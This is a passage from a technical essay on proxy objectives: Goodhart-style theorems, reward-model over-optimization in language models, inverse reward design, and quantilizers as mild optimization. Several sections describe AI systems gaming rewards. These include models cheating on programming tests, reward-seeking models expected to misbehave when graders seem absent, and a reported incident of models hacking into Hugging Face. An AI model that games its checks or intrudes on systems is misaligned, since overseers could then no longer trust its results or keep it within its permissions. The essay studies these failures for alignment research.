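| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 6.0 | −5.0 |

The proxy's average error over all plans is only 0.0011, and someone who checked a hundred plans at random would have a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong. The $2\varepsilon$ result does not rule out a large failure here, because $\varepsilon$ is the largest error, 11.

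Reward functions learned from data can have the same problem. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) show that a learned reward can have a low error on its data and still produce a policy with large *regret*, meaning one that falls far short of the best policy. They attribute this mainly to optimization shifting the policy's behaviour away from the cases in the data. They also prove that a sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret, but the error may have to be very low. For example, to rule out an error above 0.1 on a plan that makes up one case in 10,000, the average error has to be below 0.00001.

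### Leaving something out of the objective

The broken plans above are invented. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) get a similar result from a more natural starting point, a proxy that omits some of the things a person values.

In their model, the state of the world is a list of attributes, and the person's utility rises when any attribute does. The robot's proxy covers only some of the attributes. Resources are limited, so a state $s$ is possible only if its cost $C(s)$ is at most zero, and raising any attribute raises the cost. Each attribute also has a floor below which it can't go. The robot keeps changing the world until its proxy score is as high as resources allow.

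Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes. The score would rise, so the process can't have settled.

They illustrate the model with a recommender system whose designer values advertising income, good engagement, variety and the health of the community. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can total at most 100. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, the proxy is income plus engagement, and the system starts at $(3,3,6,6)$, for a utility of 18. If the system treats the two omitted attributes alike, utility first rises to 20, at $(5,5,5,5)$. It then falls to 14.1, a real but limited loss, as the system moves everything into income and engagement.

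The second theorem shows when losses can be unlimited. For any utility level $u$, however low, consider the feasible states with utility at least $u$. Suppose this set is *compact*, which here means that the robot cannot keep trading one attribute for another forever without running out of resources or dropping below $u$. A compact set contains a state with the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot can raise its score by lowering an omitted attribute, unless the floor prevents it. The new state must be outside the set, so if the floor is low enough, maximizing the proxy drives utility below $u$.

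This fits the pattern that the $2\varepsilon$ result requires. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the designer can choose a proxy that exactly equals the true utility in states where the omitted attributes keep their starting values. The error appears only when the robot starts trading those attributes away, and it is unbounded if the attributes can fall without limit.

### Which assumptions carry the conclusion

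Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, argues that compactness is the wrong condition. In his example, utility is the sum of happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, neither of which can be negative, and limited resources require $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. Maximizing happiness alone leads to about $(4.25, 0)$, where utility is about 4.25. This is a loss if we start from $(3,3)$, where utility is 6, but a gain if we start from $(2,2)$, where it is 4. The compactness condition holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether optimizing the proxy will do harm.

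The compactness condition also excludes too much, because it fails for any utility function with a worst possible level. Neth passes $x+y$ through an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1. The ranking of states and the optimizer's behavior stay the same, but the condition no longer holds.

Neth proposes a replacement called Actual Balance. It requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and that every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Together with the first theorem, this immediately implies that full optimization leaves us worse off than we started. The condition is so close to the conclusion that it hardly explains it, but we can ask whether it holds in a real case. In Neth's example, an academic department maximizes its number of publications. There, we would ask whether any number of papers could make up for their being as insignificant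 as papers can be.

I think Neth is right about compactness, and the first theorem does most of the work.

The unlimited losses come from the assumption about floors. In NeurIPS's 2020 reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, one reviewer's summary of the theorem was roughly that an optimal agent can do arbitrarily badly "if there is an arbitrarily poor area of the space". The weaker conclusion, that things end up worse than they began, assumes instead that lowering an omitted attribute always frees resources for the proxy and that the optimizer optimizes the proxy fully. The first of these assumptions could fail for the department if journals stopped accepting its worthless papers. Neth acknowledges that these results are about the long run, and neither paper's theorems about full optimization establish how soon the harm begins.

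*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a more alarming conclusion by a different argument. It compares an untrained robot, which falls over and lies there harmlessly, with a superintelligent one that rearranges the world to maximize an arbitrary objective. The paper shows that for a highly capable agent to stay above a safety threshold, its proxy objective must contain at least $d/p$ bits of information about the designer's wishes. The term $d$ measures the gap between the threshold and the performance of an agent with an arbitrary objective, and $p$ is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any one specific outcome.

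If the threshold is 0.5 on a scale where 1 is best, and an arbitrary objective achieves about 0.01, then $d$ is 2.3 bits. With $p$ at one in a billion, the designer needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which is not much by the standards of AI training. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers, since describing one safe outcome might take terabytes. Nobody has measured these quantities. The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome can't be used to predict the value of any other, whereas learned rewards are useful only because similar outcomes tend to have similar values. A second version of the theorem allows perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes, but none between groups.

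### How rarely two rewards are safe from hacking

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward and a true reward *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, improving the proxy reward can never reduce the true reward.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot only chooses which rooms to clean. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

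The first proxy is no longer safe once the robot can randomize its choices. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning the kitchen for certain and the attic with probability 0.9 earns 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward, so this second policy is worse under the proxy but better under the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. Unless two rewards weight these frequencies in effectively the same way, some small change in behaviour raises one expected reward and lowers the other. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy doesn't help, because such small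 changes are still possible. But with a finite list of policies, every reward has a non-constant unhackable partner that ranks the policies differently.

The theorem concerns whether any reversal exists, not how much true reward is lost. A proxy that is within 0.001 of the true reward for every policy will usually be hackable, but maximizing it loses at most 0.002. Some reversals are also harmless in practice, such as those involving a policy with a low proxy reward and a high true reward that the optimizer never tries. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". Researchers have to measure how much is lost. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports that true reward declines past a critical point of optimization in a wide range of environments, and uses a geometric explanation of these declines to determine when to stop optimizing.

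### Over-optimization in language models

Companies often train language models with a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting enough human judgements to measure the true reward is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. This model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels. They then optimized against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold model's score.

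They measured how far the policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting policy, which is the average log ratio of the two policies' probabilities. With $d$ as the square root of that divergence, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxy models had smaller values of $\beta$, so their gold scores began to fall at a larger $d$.

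One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and the gold model gave it 0.48. The top answer out of 100 was about a tornado, and its proxy score was much higher than the sponge's, but its gold score was −0.34. The top answer out of 30,000 was about a pothole, and its gold score was higher than the sponge's. Results from single questions are noisy, but this one also shows a limit of the method, since the gold model is only a stand-in for human judgement.

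These experiments used models from the GPT-3 era. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measured on a much larger scale how the peak's height depends on the amount of preference data. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and the study used up to 300,000 comparisons. On 128 new prompts, it took each proxy's top-scoring answer out of $n$, for $n$ up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold reward at any $n$. This peak grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. At that rate, going from 209,000 comparisons to 8.9 million would raise the peak as much as going from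 8,100 to 209,000.

Their explanation is that optimizing a reward model is much like picking the best of many Gaussian draws using noisy information. The best of $N$ draws is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above average, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the draws. Since $M$ comparisons can provide information about at most $2M$ answers, the policy can't gain more than the best of those answers would provide, however hard we optimize it.

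The measurements clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. The exact law is less certain, because $\log M$ fits almost as well for the smallest proxy, and slightly better when the labels are noisy. Aouad and colleagues used the gold reward to find each peak, so their law describes the height of the peak but not the drop after it. They selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a model to produce new ones.

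In training experiments, the fall in the true score varies widely. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes models trained on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions unlike those in training, the true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak.

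In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal model's accuracy fell almost from the start of training, from 50% after 15 steps to 44% after 30 and 33% after 45, while its proxy reward rose. Those figures come from only 84 test cases. In the final comparison, on 320 cases, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right and corrected only 4 of its earlier errors. Its answers had become 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

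Updating the proxy during training may not help for long. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), researchers repeatedly retrained a proxy that predicted only the numerical scores that a stronger expert model gave. Each time, the policy over-optimized the new version within 200 steps. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written feedback was significantly more robust.

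## Priors that choose among objectives

An observer can resolve an ambiguous objective by deciding in advance which objectives are more plausible. The household robot behaves the same way whether its crossing cost $c$ is 0.5 or 1.5, but an observer who believes that crossing costs are usually small can choose 0.5. If that belief is unfounded, the observer has no good reason to prefer 0.5.

### Bayesian and maximum-entropy inference

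In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, the observer gives each candidate reward $R$ a prior probability, then multiplies it by the probability that someone with that reward would behave as observed:

$$P(R \mid \text{behaviour}) \propto P(\text{behaviour} \mid R)\, P(R).$$

The result is a *posterior*, a weighting of all the candidate rewards after seeing the evidence, so the observer also learns how much doubt remains. Suppose the observer starts with even odds between the two costs, and a fallible robot crosses from the hall 68% of the time if $c = 0.5$ and 56% of the time if $c = 1.5$. If it crosses on 7 occasions out of 10, the probability of the lower cost rises to 60%. After 70 crossings out of 100 it is 98%, and the starting odds hardly matter. With a perfect robot, an observer who began 90% sure of the wrong cost would still be 90% sure of it after a thousand crossings, because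 the robot would cross at either cost.

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning adds a preference of a different kind. It describes each path $\xi$ by a list of features $\phi(\xi)$, such as the number of steps on grass, and looks for a distribution over paths with the same average features as the demonstrations. Many distributions qualify. The method picks the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out, which (in the simplest setting) has the form

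$$P(\xi) \propto e^{\,w \cdot \phi(\xi)},$$

where the weights $w$ define the reward. A path worth 1 more than another is about 2.7 times as likely.

This determines which distribution over paths to use, but not always which reward. If none of the available paths crosses lava, the lava count is zero on all of them, and every weight on lava gives the same path probabilities, so we can't tell from the demonstrations whether the demonstrator likes or dislikes lava.

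### Treating a stated reward as evidence

Designers often write down a reward instead of demonstrating the task. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) proposes that the agent treat this stated reward as evidence about the intended one, but only in the settings the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never considers lava, so the weight her reward gives it is accidental.

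The first step is a model of Alice. She imagines or tests how the robot will behave in a training world $\tilde M$ and chooses her stated weights $\tilde w$ accordingly. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average features of the robot's behaviour in that world when it follows $\tilde w$. If $w^*$ are her true weights, the model takes her to be more likely to state $\tilde w$ the better the resulting behaviour is by her own lights:

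$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto e^{\,\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi}.$$

A higher $\beta$ means a more competent designer.

The second step applies Bayes' theorem to get a posterior over the true weights:

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{e^{\,\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi}}{Z(w^*)}\, P(w^*).$$

Here $Z(w^*)$ sums the same exponential over every reward Alice might have stated instead. Dividing by it matters because some candidates for $w^*$ make all behaviour look good, and so don't explain why she stated this reward in particular. Computing $Z$ exactly requires solving a planning problem for each possible statement. In one of their two approximations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pretend that Alice supplied $\beta$ demonstrations of the robot's training behaviour and run maximum-entropy inference on those.

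The training world contains no lava, so the lava entry of $\tilde\phi$ is zero whatever reward Alice states, and her weight on lava drops out of both the numerator and $Z$. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the lava weight equals the prior. The robot has correctly inferred that Alice's stated reward contains no information about that weight.

The third step is to plan with this uncertainty, and here averaging is not enough. Suppose each step costs 0.1, the direct path takes 5 steps with one on lava, and the detour takes 9. The robot gives a 1% chance to lava costing an extra 10 and a 99% chance to its costing nothing extra. On average the direct path costs 0.6 and the detour 0.9, so a robot that maximizes the average reward drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a set of weights from the posterior and have the robot plan for the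 worst of them. The direct path then costs 10.5 at worst and the detour still costs 0.9. (This works only if the bad possibility turns up in the draw. At 1%, a hundred draws would miss it 37% of the time.)

Planning for the worst case again requires a reference point, because adding a constant to the features doesn't change ordinary decisions but can change which option looks safest. The researchers tried comparing each plan with the robot's starting state, the average features of its training behaviour, and the other available paths. Training behaviour worked best, which they attribute to the test maps resembling the training map. In effect, the robot kept to its training behaviour unless a departure looked good under every sampled reward.

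### What happened in Lavaland

The experiments used simulated grids. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The experiments compared the robot with one that took the stated reward literally, measuring the share of runs in which each touched lava.

In two simple versions, the robot had a direct indicator for each kind of terrain. The first version tested side effects by leaving lava out of training. The second tested reward hacking, using two sensors that agreed throughout training. On the test map, one sensor gave lava the same reading as the target, and the other gave it the same reading as grass. If the stated reward relied on the first sensor, a robot that took it literally would go into the lava. The cautious robot allowed for the possibility that the reward should rely on the other sensor, since that would have fitted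 training equally well, so it went to a target that both sensors identified as one.

Two harder versions removed the indicators. For each cell, the robot received 50 numbers drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain, and nothing labelled lava as a separate category. The intended scores were +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, a linear regression on 1,000 examples turned the raw numbers into rewards. In the other, a classifier first sorted each cell into one of the three known terrains.

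The robot that combined the posterior with worst-case planning avoided lava reliably in the simple versions, and it did about as well relative to the literal robot when given the raw numbers. The classifier made the problem much harder for every method because it had to give every lava cell a label, and on a map with several lava cells it was fairly likely to label one of them a target.

The robot avoided lava because the sampled rewards assigned it different values, not because it had learned that lava is harmful. It would have avoided an unexpected pot of gold for the same reason, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, so they expect follow-up questions to the designer to be important. They also warn that the method can't be expected to work unless the prior gives weight to a reward reasonably close to the true one. If the features were the red, green and blue values of each cell,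 a weighted sum of them probably couldn't represent a reward for avoiding lava, and the posterior would spread over rewards that were all wrong.

The designer in these experiments was also simulated, her errors followed a simple pattern, and the robot knew exactly which world she had designed for. An agent asked to delete stale branches has to guess what situation the programmer had in mind. If the programmer had been working alone until yesterday, a colleague's new branch is like the lava, but the agent needs some way of knowing that the programmer wasn't thinking of it.

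### Preferences and irrationality

Every method so far assumes a link between what people want and what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied the case where the observer must infer that link too. They split a person into a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns a reward into a policy and contains all of the person's biases and lapses. If the person's policy is $\pi$, any pair with $p(R) = \pi$ fits perfectly. One planner ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$, so it fits with every possible reward. Even someone who could predict everything a person does therefore couldn't rule out any reward.

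Every evening a person sets an alarm for 6 a.m., and every morning they switch it off and sleep until 8. The first row below gives the ordinary explanation, but the other rows fit this behavior equally well.

| What the person wants | How the person acts on it | What would help them |
|---|---|---|
| To get up at six | Weak-willed in the morning | A louder alarm |
| Nothing | Does all this regardless | Anything or nothing |
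| To do exactly what they do | Always takes the most rewarding action | Leaving them alone |
| To avoid exactly what they do | Always takes the least rewarding action | Stopping them |
| Not to get up at six | Works against their own wishes, but is weak-willed about it in the morning | Removing the alarm |

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor, the obvious remedy, makes things worse. The standard formal version measures the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and halves the prior probability for each additional bit. Running any pair that fits gives $\pi$, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for $\pi$. The second, third and fourth rows each need only that program plus a few lines, such as "reward 1 for whatever this program does", so they are among the simplest explanations available. This holds even if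 the shortest program for the person's behaviour computes that behaviour from genuine goals and biases, because the extra lines can be added to any program.

The ordinary explanation is longer because it must specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. One example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, affects what they will pay, apparently more so for chocolate than for wine. If such details make the ordinary explanation 100 bits longer, it starts out about $10^{30}$ times less probable than its degenerate rivals. Further observation can't make up the difference, because all of the pairs predict the same actions, even in new surroundings.

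The argument for those three rows has a weakness, because Armstrong and Mindermann give only informal reasons for their conjecture that sensible explanations are much longer than the minimum. Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is very short, though they would have to know that explanation first. The last row doesn't need the conjecture. It reverses the sign of both the reward and the planner, which takes a few characters in any ordinary language, so simplicity barely distinguishes what a person wants from the opposite.

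Yet people work out what others want all the time, and they often agree. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) base the research programme in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* on the assumption that machines can also learn users' intentions accurately enough, partly because most humans can and partly because machine learning handles other fuzzy concepts well given enough labelled examples. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this human ability that people must share *normative assumptions*, which go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation.

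Such assumptions can be quite ordinary. If people do not generally work against their own wishes, we can rule out the last two rows of the table. If they are usually sincere about their plans, the alarm is evidence for the first row. Labelled examples rely on a similar assumption. When a user clicks on one of two answers as the better one, the click is only more behaviour until someone decides to treat it as approval rather than a mistake. That is reasonable for most clicks, but it fails where people reliably misjudge, for instance when they are impressed by length or legal jargon.

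The theorem seems less of an obstacle in practice than it first appears, but it does show that the missing information has to come from assumptions, and the choice of assumptions isn't neutral. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and an experiment in which some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. One method they find promising starts from a planner that is rational apart from random errors and uses the data to adjust it towards the person's actual biases. A standard picture of human rationality serves as the reference point, as $x_0$ does in Tikhonov's method.

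### Training keeps what was already likely

A preference can also come from the training procedure, without anyone writing it into the objective. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy supplied answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model. At the same level of success on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their earlier abilities, while those trained by supervised fine-tuning lost much of theirs.

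A toy version of the experiment shows why. A model sees a handwritten digit and must answer with any digit of the same parity. Suppose that for a picture of a four it initially answers "4" with probability 0.3, "2" with probability 0.1 and an odd digit otherwise. Reinforcement learning samples the model's own answers and makes the correct ones more likely. If this eliminates the odd answers and keeps the ratio of "4" to "2" unchanged, the model ends up answering "4" three quarters of the time and "2" one quarter of the time. Shenfeld and colleagues show that, of all policies that are always correct, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy. The divergence is $-\ln 0.4$, or about 0.9. If the model were instead trained on the label "2" for every picture of a four, fitting those labels would require a divergence of $-\ln 0.1$, or about 2.3.

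Under some regularity conditions, policy-gradient training, the usual family of reinforcement learning methods, provably converges to the successful policy closest to the starting one. The proof assumes a finite set of answers, a reward of 0 or 1, and a set of possible policies that contains all mixtures of its members. The resulting policy is the minimum-norm solution with KL divergence as the measure of distance. In the digit example, it is also the posterior given by Bayes' theorem, with the starting model as the prior and success as the evidence.

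The experiments support the idea that staying close to the starting policy preserves old abilities. KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the toy problem and 71% in the language models. Fine-tuning the toy model on the set of correct labels closest to its starting behaviour caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. However, the best predictor of forgetting measures KL divergence in the opposite direction from the theorem, averaging over the starting policy's answers instead of the trained one's. Shenfeld and colleagues didn't test the largest models or explain why a larger shift causes more forgetting.

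Staying close to the starting model helps when most of its successes are of the right kind. Suppose a model attempting hard programming tasks passes the tests honestly 2% of the time, passes by cheating 8% of the time, and otherwise fails. Among policies that always pass, the one closest to the starting model cheats 80% of the time, with a KL divergence of 2.3 nats. A policy that always passes honestly is further away, at 3.9 nats. Staying close therefore leads to frequent cheating, even though the reward doesn't favor cheating and the starting model cheated only occasionally.

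Real training runs show a similar pattern. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using how common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning, and how much better than average it scores, to predict how it will change during training. The report's equation for reward, with one constant fitted on a single run, predicted the reward gains in 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79.

Training can also spread unrewarded behaviours. If half of a model's answers use headings, and 60% of those are right compared with 40% of the rest, keeping only the right answers raises the share with headings from 50% to 60%. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a small simulated policy, where an unrewarded trait became more or less common depending on its correlation with what was rewarded. A trait that no available action displayed stayed at zero however well it would have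 scored, just as a reward with zero prior probability stays at zero in Bayesian inference. This is one reason to work on the model before reinforcement learning begins, as Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* proposes.

More training helps only if the solutions earn different rewards. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) follows an agent looking for cheese in a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and at a random location in the others. The agent first learned to drift up and left, then to head for that corner, collecting the cheese if it lay on the way. The random placements eventually corrected these simpler policies, and the agent learned to go straight to the cheese. Training against a test suite that accepts cheats provides no such correction.

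### Varied training and reward-seeking

Training on more varied tasks could stop narrow shortcuts like the one in the cheese example from working, but it may also favour broader ones. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, with the amount of computation held fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as working out what the grader will reward.

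A rough calculation shows how varied training environments can overcome a prior that favors shortcuts. Suppose each round of training doubles the weight of any strategy it rewards. A shortcut specific to one environment starts with weight 100, and reward-seeking starts with weight 1. After ten rounds in a single environment, the shortcut is still ahead by 100 to 1. If the ten rounds are instead spread over ten environments, each with its own shortcut, each shortcut doubles only once, to 200. Reward-seeking doubles in every round, to 1,024, and ends up ahead of each shortcut by about 5 to 1. *Physics of RL* reached a similar conclusion earlier with a more careful toy model, in which enough variety let reward-seeking dominate no matter how improbable it was at the start.

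Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. A reward-seeking model reasons about what will score well and acts accordingly. It may decide not to rig a test because a grader would probably notice, and so behave as intended. Meinke, a co-author of van der Weij's, thinks that current models tend to become reward-seekers and that they will misbehave once they expect graders to be absent or easy to fool. He points to an incident in which models hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Training had surely never rewarded that act, so he attributes it to a more general pursuit of reward.

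The prediction also covers doing what the user meant, since that strategy works across environments too. In the calculation above, it would fall behind reward-seeking only in rounds where a grader rewarded cheating, by a factor of two each time. Which of the two general strategies wins therefore depends on how common each was at the start and how often the graders were wrong.

The evidence from trained models is mixed. OpenAI's o3 increasingly sided with its grader as training went on. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate that result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but didn't find the effect. Differences in the amount or variety of training might explain this, but so might many other differences between the two models.

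A model that is easy to reshape is not necessarily safer. In *Training for Alignment*, the economists Gao and Wolitzky (2026) model a trainer who prescribes actions in some situations and an agent that adopts new preferences, balancing its loss under the old preferences against its loss under the new ones. The weight on the old preferences acts as the regularization strength. Because the agent moves only part of the way, the trainer does best to over-correct, prescribing actions that go beyond the ones it wants. More flexible preferences help the trainer when it knows which preferences are possible and these include fully aligned ones. Without that knowledge, flexibility can do harm, because the agent may generalize from the prescribed actions to preferences the trainer never considered. A sufficiently pessimistic trainer may do best not to train the agent at all.

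## Quantilizers and limited optimization

An agent with a flawed objective could keep it and use *mild optimization*, which means pursuing an objective without searching for its extreme maximum. A simple version is *satisficing*, the economist Herbert Simon's word for taking the first option that is good enough. But a threshold doesn't distinguish between the plans above it. If an agent has to raise a thousand dollars, doing a week of honest work and emptying a stranger's bank account both meet the threshold.

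Some designs add a second criterion. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes agents that aim for an expected result within a chosen range, then use safety criteria to select among the plans that would achieve it. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment nonprofit, suggested staying close to what people ordinarily do. MIRI's *New paper* summarizes her design, the *quantilizer*.

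### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer needs a proxy objective to score plans, a reference distribution $\pi_0$ that gives each plan's probability in ordinary behaviour, and a fraction $q$ between 0 and 1. It chooses a plan in three steps:

1. Rank the plans by proxy score.
2. Starting from the top, collect plans until their reference probabilities add up to $q$. If the last plan would push the total past $q$, count only the part that fits.
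3. Pick one of the collected plans at random, in proportion to the probability counted for it.

With $q = 1$, a quantilizer imitates the reference distribution. As $q$ approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer restricted to plans that the reference distribution sometimes produces.

Suppose a company wants an agent to reduce customer complaints, and the proxy score measures how far the number of complaints falls. Ordinary staff answer complaints one by one with probability 0.90, which scores 1. With probability 0.0999 they fix the fault behind most of the complaints, which scores 2. With probability 0.0001 they take down the complaints form, which scores 10 but does 100 units of harm that the proxy leaves out. A maximizer always takes down the form. A 10% quantilizer samples from the top-scoring tenth of what staff would do, which consists of exactly the last two actions, so it takes down the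 form 0.1% of the time and otherwise fixes the fault.

| $q$ | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Average proxy score | Average after hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitation) | 90% | 9.99% | 0.01% | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| 50% | 80% | 19.98% | 0.02% | 1.20 | 1.18 |
| 10% | 0% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 2.01 | 1.91 |
| 1% | 0% | 99% | 1% | 2.08 | 1.08 |
| 0.01% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10.00 | −90.00 |

Going from 10% to 1% raises the proxy score by only 0.07 but makes the exploit ten times as likely.

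The quantilizer's guarantee follows from the algorithm in two lines. Step 2 counts at most $\pi_0(a)$ for any plan $a$, and step 3 divides that by $q$. The probability $Q(a)$ that the quantilizer picks $a$ therefore satisfies

$$Q(a) \le \frac{\pi_0(a)}{q}.$$

Let $c(a) \ge 0$ be the cost of plan $a$ that the proxy leaves out. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up over all plans gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c].$$

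The expected hidden cost of a 10% quantilizer is at most 10 times that of ordinary behaviour, and that of a 1% quantilizer is at most 100 times. In the complaints example, ordinary behaviour has an expected hidden cost of 0.01, and the two quantilizers reach their limits exactly, at 0.1 and 1. These limits hold even if nobody knows which plans are costly or why.

### Why no other rule does better

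Suppose all we know about the hidden cost of ordinary behaviour is its average and that it is never negative. We want a rule whose expected cost is at most ten times that average, however the cost is distributed among plans. The rule must keep every plan within ten times its probability under ordinary behaviour, because all of the cost might lie with a plan that exceeds this cap. A 10% quantilizer achieves the highest average score under the cap by giving the top-scoring plan as much probability as the cap allows, then the next plan, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

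A quantilizer chooses at random for the same reason. A reader of *Explained Simply Quantilizers* asked why it shouldn't always take the plan at the 95th percentile. If there are a thousand equally likely plans, always taking one makes it a thousand times as likely as before, and that plan might be the disaster. Another reader suggested drawing from the 85th to the 95th percentile to avoid the most extreme plans. This respects the cap but gives up some of the score without improving the guarantee, since the harmful plans might lie in that range instead. Cutting off the highest scores would help if we had reason to suspect them in particular, as we would with the complaints form, but the optimality result assumes that we have no such reason.

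Written as an optimization problem, a quantilizer maximizes the expected proxy score subject to

$$\max_a \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} \le \frac{1}{q}.$$

Quantilization is a form of regularization that keeps the agent close to the reference distribution, where distance is the largest ratio of the agent's probability for an action to the reference probability. A larger $q$ keeps the agent closer. The quantilizer's limit on hidden costs, like Tikhonov's limit on the effect of errors in the data, holds even if the reference point is far from the right answer. The limit is of little use, though, if ordinary behaviour already has high hidden costs.

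Quantilizing can also make the choice more stable. The agent that switched from a software update to replacing the billing system did so because one score rose by 0.02. If those two plans each have a reference probability of 5% and all other plans score lower, a 10% quantilizer picks each of the two half the time, whichever scores higher. Small score changes affect a plan's chance of being picked only if the plan is near the cutoff.

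### When imitating or maximizing is better

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes true performance as $U + I$, where $U$ is the proxy score and $I$ is everything the proxy leaves out, whether benefits or costs. He assumes that the people who demonstrate the task do tolerably well on $I$, so that it averages at least $-k$ over their behaviour, and compares the true performance each strategy can guarantee in the worst case.

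If the hidden part can be arbitrarily bad but never better than some $c \ge 0$, the expected performance of a quantilizer is at least

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[U] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}\,c .$$

With $c = 0$, $k = 0.01$ and $q = 0.1$, this gives the 1.91 in the table. The last term is needed because hidden benefits can mask hidden costs. If staff sometimes harm customers but also do them unrecorded favours that balance the harm, the hidden part averages zero. But a quantilizer might drop the favours and cause the harm ten times as often.

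Carey proves that quantilizing gives the best guarantee in this setting, but the best $q$ may be 1, which is imitation. In the complaints example, the 10% quantilizer adds about 0.9 to the average proxy score and multiplies the hidden harm by ten. The quantilizer stops being worthwhile once the harm from taking down the form exceeds about 1,000.

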